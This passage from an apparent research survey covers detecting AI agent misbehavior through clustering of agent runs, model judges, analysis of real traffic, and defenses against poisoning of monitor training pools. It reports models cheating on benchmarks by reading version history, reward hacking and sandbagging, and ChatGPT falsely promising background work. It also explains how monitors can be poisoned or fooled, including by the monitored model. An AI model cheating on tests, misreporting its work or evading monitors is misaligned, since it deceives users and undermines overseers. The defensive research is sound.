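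### Hodoscope

Reviewers can get through a long list faster if similar examples appear together and the strangest groups come first. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool for this. It compares groups of agent runs, such as different models on the same test or one model on different tests, in these steps:

1. Split each run into single actions, each consisting of a command and the response to it.
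2. Have a language model summarize what each action did and why, in about 20 words. The summary leaves out names of files and libraries, so searching for a function looks the same in any project.
3. Turn each summary into a vector of 3,072 numbers with an embedding model, then place the vectors on a flat map that keeps similar ones close together.
4. Estimate how densely each group fills each part of the map, and subtract the average density of the other groups.
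5. Show the map to a reviewer, with the areas where one group is overrepresented in red. Clicking on a point brings up the original action.

The tool can also produce a list of actions to review. It favors actions that are in the red areas and far from those already picked, so that one large cluster doesn't fill the list. The other groups take the place of a trusted reference set, although nobody has established that their behavior is normal.

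Hodoscope's main discovery was a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which an agent rewrites code that has been removed from a software project. The removed code was still in the project's version history. On the map, MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of commands that read this history, and the model was copying the answers. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The scores are all consistent with a benchmark of 16 tasks. In that case, the other models each lost only about two successes, while MiniMax-M2.5 lost five of its eight.

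Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the tool could find known cheating. ImpossibleBench contains coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. In SWE-bench, agents try to fix real software problems, and an outdated setup had let one model, iQuest-Coder, read future fixes. The table shows how many actions a reviewer would have to read to reach the first clear case, averaged over ten random samples.

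| Test | Actions by the group examined | Clear cheating | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 940 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 26,375 | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 4,006 | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Hodoscope therefore reduced the amount of reading by a factor of 6 to 23. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, starting with the densest parts of the map worked almost as well, probably because nearly identical commands form their own tight cluster. Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench, where mapping the raw text instead put the first case at position 31, no better than random order.

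Finding the first case is also a lenient test. On average, 5.6 of the first 20 actions on the list were clear cheating on Commit0, but only 1.2 on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench. The rules for counting a case were strict, so the true numbers may be higher. Even so, a reviewer has to pick out the bad actions from many that are merely distinctive.

All of these tests used benchmark runs, not user traffic. Benchmark runs are already sorted by model and task, and every agent attempts similar work. A company could group its traffic by model version, customer or month, but many of the differences between groups would come from what users asked for. The cheating in these tests was also more common than most deployment misbehavior is likely to be. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a behavior that occurs in only one or a few runs may not form a visible cluster, and that one that is equally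 common in every group produces little contrast.

Processing 11,855 long actions cost about $35, or roughly $3,000 per million. Cheaper models did about as well, reaching the first case within four actions on all three tests.

### Models as reviewers

Most teams can't read ten thousand flags, so a language model usually reviews them first. But it may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent reading the version history on SWE-bench, the model labeled this "a routine investigation step". It flagged the same action as a problem after they described the known exploit.

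Examples found by reviewers can supply this missing knowledge. In under ten minutes, Zhong and colleagues picked six cheating actions from Hodoscope's map of ImpossibleBench. They added these actions, with comments, to the instructions of four model judges, which then scored complete runs.

| Judge | AUROC before | AUROC after | Caught at a 5% false positive rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
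| GPT-4o mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, high reasoning | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86.0% | 58.0% |

The examples raised the weakest judge's AUROC by 6.5 points, but it still caught nothing at a usable threshold. The strongest judge got much worse, perhaps because it focused too narrowly on the patterns the examples described. Zhong and colleagues tried only one set of examples, so a different set might do better. Builders should test any such change on labeled cases before adopting it, particularly if the judge is already good.

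Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested newer judges on agent logs that people had labeled for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best judges caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Hall and Thompson consider such judges very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not dependable enough when nearly every case must be caught. Two of the models they tried, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the logs.

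A judge of this quality would still considerably reduce the number of examples to review. At ε = 0.1%, the detector in the earlier table flags 970 cases of misbehavior and 9,990 normal examples. If a judge keeps 80% of the misbehavior and 5% of the normal examples, about 780 cases and 500 false alarms remain. The share of correct flags rises from 9% to 61%, but a fifth of the misbehavior the detector flagged is lost.

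This assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the detector's. The judge may wrongly flag the same normal examples that the detector does, so the real improvement could be smaller. Builders should measure the judge's error rates on flagged examples rather than on random traffic.

When METR investigated the agents that broke into Hugging Face, it had to rely on models to review the agents' roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It spent about $400,000 on model use for the analysis. Hall and Thompson quote METR's warning that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. An agent that explains its actions persuasively might therefore get past such a reviewer. A person might notice this by checking a sample of the dismissed flags as well as the confirmed ones.

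The model under review can also do the first review itself. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which Claude rates each conversation right after responding and assigns it a priority for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation. The system looks for misuse by people, and using it to detect the model's own misbehavior would mean trusting a model that may be misbehaving to report on itself.

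### How developers study real traffic

Developers already search their traffic for problems they did not anticipate, mostly by clustering text rather than analyzing activations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for this. A model summarizes each conversation, an algorithm groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

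In one cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a detector that scores conversations one at a time would have had nothing to flag. Further investigation showed that the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues also used the clusters to correct existing detectors. They had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often the safety classifiers had flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements revealed errors in the classifiers. They wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

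Privacy protections limit what such a tool can show. In ordinary use, Clio removes private details from the summaries, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model check the cluster descriptions for any private details that remain. Discarding small clusters protects individuals but also hides rare misbehavior. At ε = 0.01%, a run on 100,000 conversations would contain about ten cases, which is fewer than the minimum cluster size of 50 conversations that *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives as an example.

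For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum cluster size and the final check, lets a small number of authorized staff link results to accounts, and has people review suspicious clusters before it acts. Tamkin and colleagues point out that, even then, Clio finds patterns across many conversations and is not useful for a single extreme case. In their privacy tests, the remaining private information was too rare to detect, but they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy. *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from such summaries, so companies should still restrict who can see them.

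OpenAI has used users' reactions to help find misbehavior. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened and then work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it could not do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows of the user's data. The method would be less useful against an agent that hides what it does, because a user who suspects nothing has no reason to get upset.

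A newer approach generates the traffic before release. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then searched the replies for new kinds of misbehavior. In a retrospective test, they found calculator hacking, which had first appeared with GPT-5.1. Forecasts of how often it would happen were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the actual rate was 21 times higher than the predicted 1.7 per 100,000 replies, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one.

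This technique could help avoid harmless clusters, because if the old and new models answer the same messages, a new customer cannot account for the differences between their replies. The replies could also serve as an unlabeled pool before any user has seen the new model. But the pool would not include replies to the messages new users send, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

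The conversations developers can use are also not a random sample. The main study by Williams and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million of them, from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, the coding agent Codex and traffic from other companies' software. Many of the agents that could do real damage operate in these excluded settings. To study coding agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs by OpenAI's own employees.

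Outside researchers have even less data, because companies generally cannot share private conversations with them, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data.

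### A review routine

A company that puts these pieces together could repeat the following steps for each new pool:

1. Find the directions that pass the noise check and make a separate list for each. Split every list by sign, because misbehavior usually pushes the activations one way, while a squared score mixes both ends.
2. Draw a sample from each list. Take some of the highest scores and some flags at random, and limit how many come from one customer or one type of task. If 9% of the flags are right, 20 random flags will contain no misbehavior about 16% of the time, but 50 will contain none only about 1% of the time.
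3. Have a model sort the samples and people read the cases it considers serious, along with some that it dismissed. They should see the whole run and not just the flagged step, since a command such as reading a version history looks innocent by itself.
4. Label each example as misbehavior, harmless or unclear, and write a sentence on what the examples in the direction have in common. If a direction turns out to be mostly Japanese documentation, the builders can correct the provisional labels of the whole cluster at once, which removes the kind of shared error that misleads a trained classifier.
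5. Read a random sample of unflagged traffic too. This gives a rough limit on what the detector misses, though a weak one: if 1,000 examples contain no misbehavior, the rate among unflagged examples could still be about 0.3%.
6. Update the monitor. Add harmless groups to the trusted set, and use the confirmed cases to train a probe or to improve the judge's instructions.
7. Keep some confirmed cases out of training and test each new version of the monitor on them, together with planted cases and later normal traffic. OpenAI tests its internal monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI also turned the failures it had observed into evaluations, and found that models which did better on them behaved more safely in use.

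## Protecting the pool from poisoning

The review routine feeds traffic back into the detector, so anyone who can shape the traffic has some influence over what the detector learns. Pool poisoning means deliberately placing traffic in the pool to make the resulting detector worse, whereas evasion means crafting an input to get past a finished detector. Training on the pool adds the risk of poisoning to the risk of evasion that a fixed monitor already faces.

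### Who can influence the pool

Users have the most direct access to the pool. They choose what to ask, how often, and from how many accounts, but they usually cannot see or change other people's traffic.

Agents also read web pages, emails and code repositories, and this content affects their activations along with the user's request. Someone who writes a page that many agents read can therefore influence the traffic of many honest accounts without having an account.

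The monitored model contributes the largest share of the pool, since it produces every reply and action in it. Separate conversations normally share no memory, so copies of the model could coordinate only by arriving at the same behavior independently. The model can also damage the pool unintentionally, by misbehaving so often on one type of task that the misbehavior looks normal there.

By poisoning the pool, an attacker can make misbehavior look normal if similar examples get into the data that define normal variation. The attacker can also hide a direction behind larger ones, as the harmless new customer did by accident in the earlier example, or cause so many false alarms that reviewers stop looking. Suppose reviewers can read 500 flags a day and the detector usually raises 200, half of them correct. If an attacker sends enough odd but harmless traffic to add 10,000 flags, a random sample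 of 500 will include only about 5 of the 100 real cases.

*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) measured this kind of damage on the spam filter SpamBayes. Adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000 (1% of the new total) made the filter block so much legitimate mail that it was unusable.

Language model reviewers add another weak point, because the text they read can contain instructions aimed at them. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) deals with this problem and with tampering in the reference material that a retrieval-augmented detector looks up.

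### What an adversary can do in theory

In the simplest model of contamination, each example is bad with probability ε, and the bad examples come from a fixed distribution. Like Diakonikolas and colleagues, Dong and colleagues prove their guarantees against a stronger adversary, who sees the data and replaces a fraction ε of it. Replacing examples helps the adversary because it can remove those that would have balanced the bad ones.

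*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) assumes an attacker who can add examples but not modify existing ones, since modifying them would first require breaking into the system. A user who tries to poison the pool fits this description. The monitored model is closer to an attacker who can modify examples, because when it misbehaves on a task, the misbehavior enters the pool in place of the normal answer it could have given.

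With only a limit on the variance of normal traffic, the unavoidable error in the mean is of order √ε, as described earlier. An example with a single activation and a variance limit of 1 shows why. In a large pool, 99% of the values are 0 and 1% are 10. There are two possible explanations:

- All normal traffic has the value 0, and an attacker added the rest. The normal mean is 0.
- The 10s are legitimate and come from a few users with unusual work. The normal mean is 0.1, and the variance is 0.99, which is within the limit.

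The pool is the same under both explanations, so any estimate of the normal mean is wrong by at least 0.05 under one of them. For a general ε, the rare value is 1/√ε and the two possible means are √ε apart.

If as much as half the pool may be poisoned, an estimate based on the pool alone can be off by any amount. For example, if half the values are 0 and half are 100, the pool can't show which half is normal. A trusted reference set can, but only for the kinds of traffic it covers.

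An attacker can cause this problem with a small share of all traffic. If a pool of a million conversations includes 500 legitimate ones of a given task type, an attacker who plants 500 more makes up half of that type with only 0.05% of the pool. Builders who estimate normal variation separately for each task type should therefore check how many independent sources each type has.

Even when the guarantees hold, a good estimate of the normal mean does not ensure that the detector will catch any particular share of misbehavior. In the earlier Gaussian example, with ε at 1%, misbehavior moved the mean by only 0.05. An algorithm could leave all the misbehavior in the pool and still keep the error in the mean below √ε, which is 0.1. At this contamination rate, doing so would push the error above 0.1 only if the misbehavior were more than 10 standard deviations from the normal mean.

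### What poisoning did to a network detector

Network security researchers ran into this problem early because many intrusion detectors learn what is normal from live traffic. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Nelson's thesis gives the results in detail.

The detector measures traffic volumes on the links of a network. It treats the few directions in which these volumes vary most as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside them. Every week, it relearns these directions from the previous week's traffic.

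In the tests, the attacker wanted to send a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm its target, along one route without setting off the alarm. During the training week, the attacker sent extra traffic along that route, which increased the variance there. The normal directions then turned toward the route, so the later flood looked more like ordinary variation.

The experiments used traffic records from Abilene, a US research network with 144 routes. The table shows how often the detector missed the flood, averaged over the routes.

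| Average extra traffic on the affected links | What the attacker could observe | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.67% |
| 10% | One link | 28% |
| 10% | The whole network | 38% |
| 30% | The whole network | about 90% |

The robust version, also called Antidote, missed about half as many floods as the standard detector at any level of poisoning. It replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the standard deviation is 39 but the median absolute deviation is 1. An attacker has to control half the values to move the median absolute deviation arbitrarily far. Antidote also sets its alarm threshold using medians and a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian.

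On clean traffic, the robust version was only slightly worse than the standard one, and with 5% extra traffic it was already better. But the strongest attack in these tests was designed to defeat the standard detector. Nelson leaves open how well Antidote would withstand an attack designed for it, so these results may overstate its protection.

A pool-based detector that whitens with a trusted set treats high variance as a sign of possible misbehavior rather than normal variation, so extra traffic in the direction of the misbehavior would make that direction more suspicious. The network results apply more directly when builders estimate normal variation from the pool itself or add pool traffic to the trusted set.

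### Slow poisoning

Many systems discard whatever the current detector flags and train the next version on the rest. Nelson tested whether an attacker could get around this filtering by adding a little more traffic each week. The tests used simulated traffic with stable patterns because the real records changed too much from week to week for the PCA detector to work reliably, even without an attack.

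When the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 5% a week, the standard detector missed half of the floods after three weeks. To get the same result in a single week, the attacker had to increase traffic by about 18%. At the slower growth rates, the detector rejected only about 5% of the poisoned traffic each week, and the rest was used to train the next version.

Antidote resisted the poisoning better. With growth of 2% a week, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, while the standard detector missed more than half. With growth of 5% or 15%, Antidote's miss rate rose for a few weeks and then fell, because it began to reject more of the poisoned traffic.

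If a trusted set automatically adds whatever the detector passes, it could drift in the same way, because each addition might look minor even when the total change is large.

### Cleaning the data by votes across time

Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), tried to clean unlabeled training data by assuming that most attacks are brief. They divided 300 hours of web traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model of normal traffic on each. Each model classified every packet in a further 100 hours of traffic as normal or abnormal. The researchers trained the final detector without the packets that too many models had classified as abnormal.

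They tested this on three servers with two intrusion detectors. Without cleaning, the detector Anagram caught none of the attack packets, because it had learned from its training data to treat the attacks as normal. With cleaning, it caught all of them, with a false positive rate of 0.10% to 0.34%. The other detector, Payl, improved less and caught 61% to 87%. Its false positive rate also rose on two of the servers, in one case from 0.8% to 6.6%.

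These results are from a favorable test. Each server's test traffic contained fewer than 100 attack packets, and the researchers chose the voting threshold that gave the best detection. When they put one attack into every slice and into the data for the final model, Anagram's catch rate fell to between 29% and 38%.

This weakness matters for AI misbehavior because the same model runs in every time slice. If it cheats on one task in a thousand, a slice with 10,000 tasks will contain about ten cases. Slicing the traffic by customer or model version may work better if most of those groups contain no misbehavior.

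Cretu and colleagues dealt with persistent attacks by having servers share their models of abnormal traffic. If at least one server had recognized the attack, the others could remove it from their own training data. In tests with one poisoned server and two clean ones, sharing raised the average detection rate from about 45–52% to 100%.

A quick method of combining the models took less than 30 seconds but raised the false positive rate by a factor of roughly two or more. A slower method avoided this increase but took 11 to 33 minutes. Participants who share models must also trust each other, since one of them could send a misleading model.

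Companies with different AI models could not easily share directions in activation space, because the same direction may represent something different in each model. They could share descriptions or examples of the misbehavior instead.

*Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that existing data cleaning algorithms still fail for unsupervised anomaly detection. One problem it describes is that large neural networks can memorize the anomalies in their training data and then treat them as normal.

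### Fixed filters and filters fitted to the pool

A defense that withstands known attacks may still fail against a better one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated upper limits on the damage that any attack of a given size could do. In their setup, the defender removes examples too far from the average of their class, then trains a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker knows the clean data and exactly how the defense works.

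The researchers compared a filter that uses the true class averages, which poisoning cannot change, with one that calculates the averages from the poisoned data. In the table, "poison added" is a percentage of the clean data, so 30% means about 23% of the combined data is poisoned.

| Task | Poison added | Error without poison | Error with the fixed filter | Error with the fitted filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
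| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Photos of dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| Positive and negative film reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | not tested |

The 4% figures are for the strongest attacks the researchers tried. The calculated limits for any attack were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photos. These limits are approximate, since they assume that data is plentiful and that the filter does not remove important clean examples.

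With the fitted filter, the poison moved the class averages, which let the attacker place examples well outside the original boundary. Both image tasks were still certifiably resistant at 5% poison or less. A fixed filter therefore helped most under heavy poisoning.

The film reviews show that a fixed filter is not always enough. The review data had 89,527 dimensions, one for each distinct word, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive. This gave the attacker many ways to influence the classifier while staying inside the filter's limits. Activations have fewer dimensions, but many of them may also be irrelevant to misbehavior.

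*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) later presented attacks that got past defenses of this kind. Exact guarantees are also hard to compute. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the smallest change to the training data that would alter the prediction for one chosen example is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper gives ways to calculate upper and lower limits instead.

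*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates how many poisoned examples an attacker would need to make an attack look normal to several standard unsupervised detectors, including the local outlier factor. Builders could use such estimates when choosing a detector.

### How little poison can be enough

Some detectors fail after only a few poisoned examples. *WAPP* (2026) studies firewalls that learn from live traffic which inputs a website should accept. In a test on a username field with 990 legitimate training records, about two poisoned records (0.2%) weakened protection and about five (0.5%) broke it.

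A rule that accepts everything resembling past traffic is especially vulnerable to poisoning because each bad record can widen what it accepts. WeightWatch's range of normal values has this weakness. Covariance is less sensitive to a few outliers of ordinary size. If 0.2% of the examples are bad, they must be about 11 standard deviations from the mean to raise the variance by 25%.

*WAPP* also tested a filter that screens traffic for trustworthiness before the firewall learns from it. The filter checks factors such as how many sources sent a value, how spread out the requests were over time, and whether the existing firewall had flagged them. On a dataset with 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records, it raised a measure of resistance to poisoning from 53% to 90%, compared with 62% for an older statistical method.

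The firewall succeeded on usernames but let attacks through in a free-text field, even when its training data contained no poison. Legitimate text varies so much that the firewall could not learn a narrow definition of normal. Chatbot traffic is mostly free text, so the success on usernames may not carry over to it.

### Freezing the trusted set

The simplest protection is to whiten with a trusted set that does not change automatically. New traffic then cannot alter the measure of normal variation. It can still add misleading directions, which is another reason to review each direction separately.

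A frozen set becomes outdated, so ordinary changes in use cause more and more false alarms. Builders eventually have to add new examples, and planted traffic can get in with them.

For example, suppose harmless-looking traffic makes up 5% of the pool, misbehavior makes up another 1%, and both shift the activations by 5 standard deviations in the same direction. The pool's variance in that direction is 2.41, compared with 1 in the original trusted set, and this difference is easy to detect. If reviewers read a few examples, judge the cluster harmless and add it to the trusted set at a share of 5%, the trusted set's variance in that direction rises to 2.19.

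The pool then varies only 1.10 times as much as the trusted set. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, that excess is indistinguishable from noise, so the comparison no longer reveals the misbehavior. Reviewers can reduce this risk by requiring examples from many unrelated accounts. The builders can also keep scoring traffic against the original set, though this will repeatedly flag clusters they already know.

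Freezing does not help if the original trusted set was contaminated, so that set needs more careful checking than later traffic. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that studies of detectors that keep learning do not fully cover this kind of contamination.

### Limiting the weight of each account

Capping how much each account contributes means an attacker needs more accounts to poison the pool on a large scale. If the pool has 500,000 conversations after capping and no account may contribute more than 50, one account controls at most 0.01% of it. Controlling 1% would take 100 accounts. The cap therefore limits an attacker's control of the training traffic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits on the effect of poisoning both when attackers have full control of that traffic and when their control is limited.

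The cap also removes useful data. Suppose one business customer's agent handles 20,000 tasks and deletes logs in 1% of them. The full data contain 200 such cases, but a random sample of 50 tasks would contain none about 60% of the time. The company should therefore apply the cap only when fitting the detector and still score all of the customer's traffic.

Limiting how much each account contributes to the pool does little against a poisoned web page that agents read for many customers. Builders could also cap the weight of each outside source, if they record which sources each agent used. Neither cap limits the influence of the monitored model, because it contributes to every conversation.

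### Delaying updates and keeping old versions

If the company waits a month before using new traffic, it has time to discover fake accounts and remove their conversations. But the detector also learns from real misbehavior a month later. At 100 cases a day, about 3,000 cases would occur in the meantime, and the existing monitors would have to catch them.

Waiting does not stop slow poisoning. An increase of 2% a week looks small each time but compounds to about 22% after ten weeks. Developers should therefore compare each new version with a much older one as well as with the version it replaces.

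Refitting from scratch also limits the buildup of errors, as in Wang and colleagues' defense for continuous training. When 3% of users were malicious, a new model reached 99% accuracy on its main task before the backdoor worked more than 1% of the time, so stopping training early was effective. When 25% were malicious, the model learned the backdoor first. Refitting from scratch therefore still needs a filter that keeps the malicious share low.

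The company can undo an update only if it has saved each version of the detector, along with the trusted set, the review labels and a record of the traffic used. If the March version learned from planted traffic, the April version may have inherited the problem through examples that the March version accepted as normal, so the company would have to return to February's version. Keeping these records takes storage and may conflict with promises to delete users' data.

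### Testing known misbehavior before each update

The confirmed cases saved during review also help against poisoning, because builders can hold back an update if the new version misses too many of them. *ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a similar plan for a network intrusion detector that would retrain on captured traffic, with each new version checked against a protected set of examples. *WAPP* replays traffic through the firewall before enforcing a new rule. WAPP's confidence score could not replace this test, because it mostly reflected how much evidence supported a rule, not whether the rule was safe.

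Poisoning is another reason to report results for each behavior separately. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) found that poisoning 0.5% of the training data was enough for a targeted attack on a system that identifies vehicles by sound. It also proves that checking overall accuracy is not enough to detect an attack on a rare class. If 20 of 1,000 saved cases involve copying passwords, a new detector could miss all 20 while its overall catch rate falls by no more than 2 percentage points.

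Builders should also test normal traffic from different groups of users, since an attack may aim to cause false alarms. These tests take time to prepare and cover only known problems. Builders should keep the saved test cases secret, because an attacker who knew them could damage detection of other misbehavior without affecting the test results.

### Keeping the fixed monitor

Poisoning is another reason to keep the old fixed monitor running beside the new detector and to raise an alarm when either one flags an example. Poisoning the pool cannot change the fixed monitor's rule or threshold, so that monitor will catch the same misbehavior as before. In the earlier Gaussian example, with each monitor at a 1% false positive rate, the combined system would still catch at least 26% of misbehavior if poisoning made the new detector useless.

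Together, the two monitors flag at most 2% of normal traffic, and less if some of their false alarms overlap. For a million normal examples a day, that means up to 20,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

If reviewers cannot handle the increase, the builders can set each monitor to a false positive rate of 0.5%, which keeps the combined rate at or below 1%. In the Gaussian example, the fixed monitor would then catch about 19% of misbehavior and the pool-based detector about 95%. Each monitor should have its own review queue, so that reviewers still get to the fixed monitor's flags if the pool-based detector raises many false alarms.
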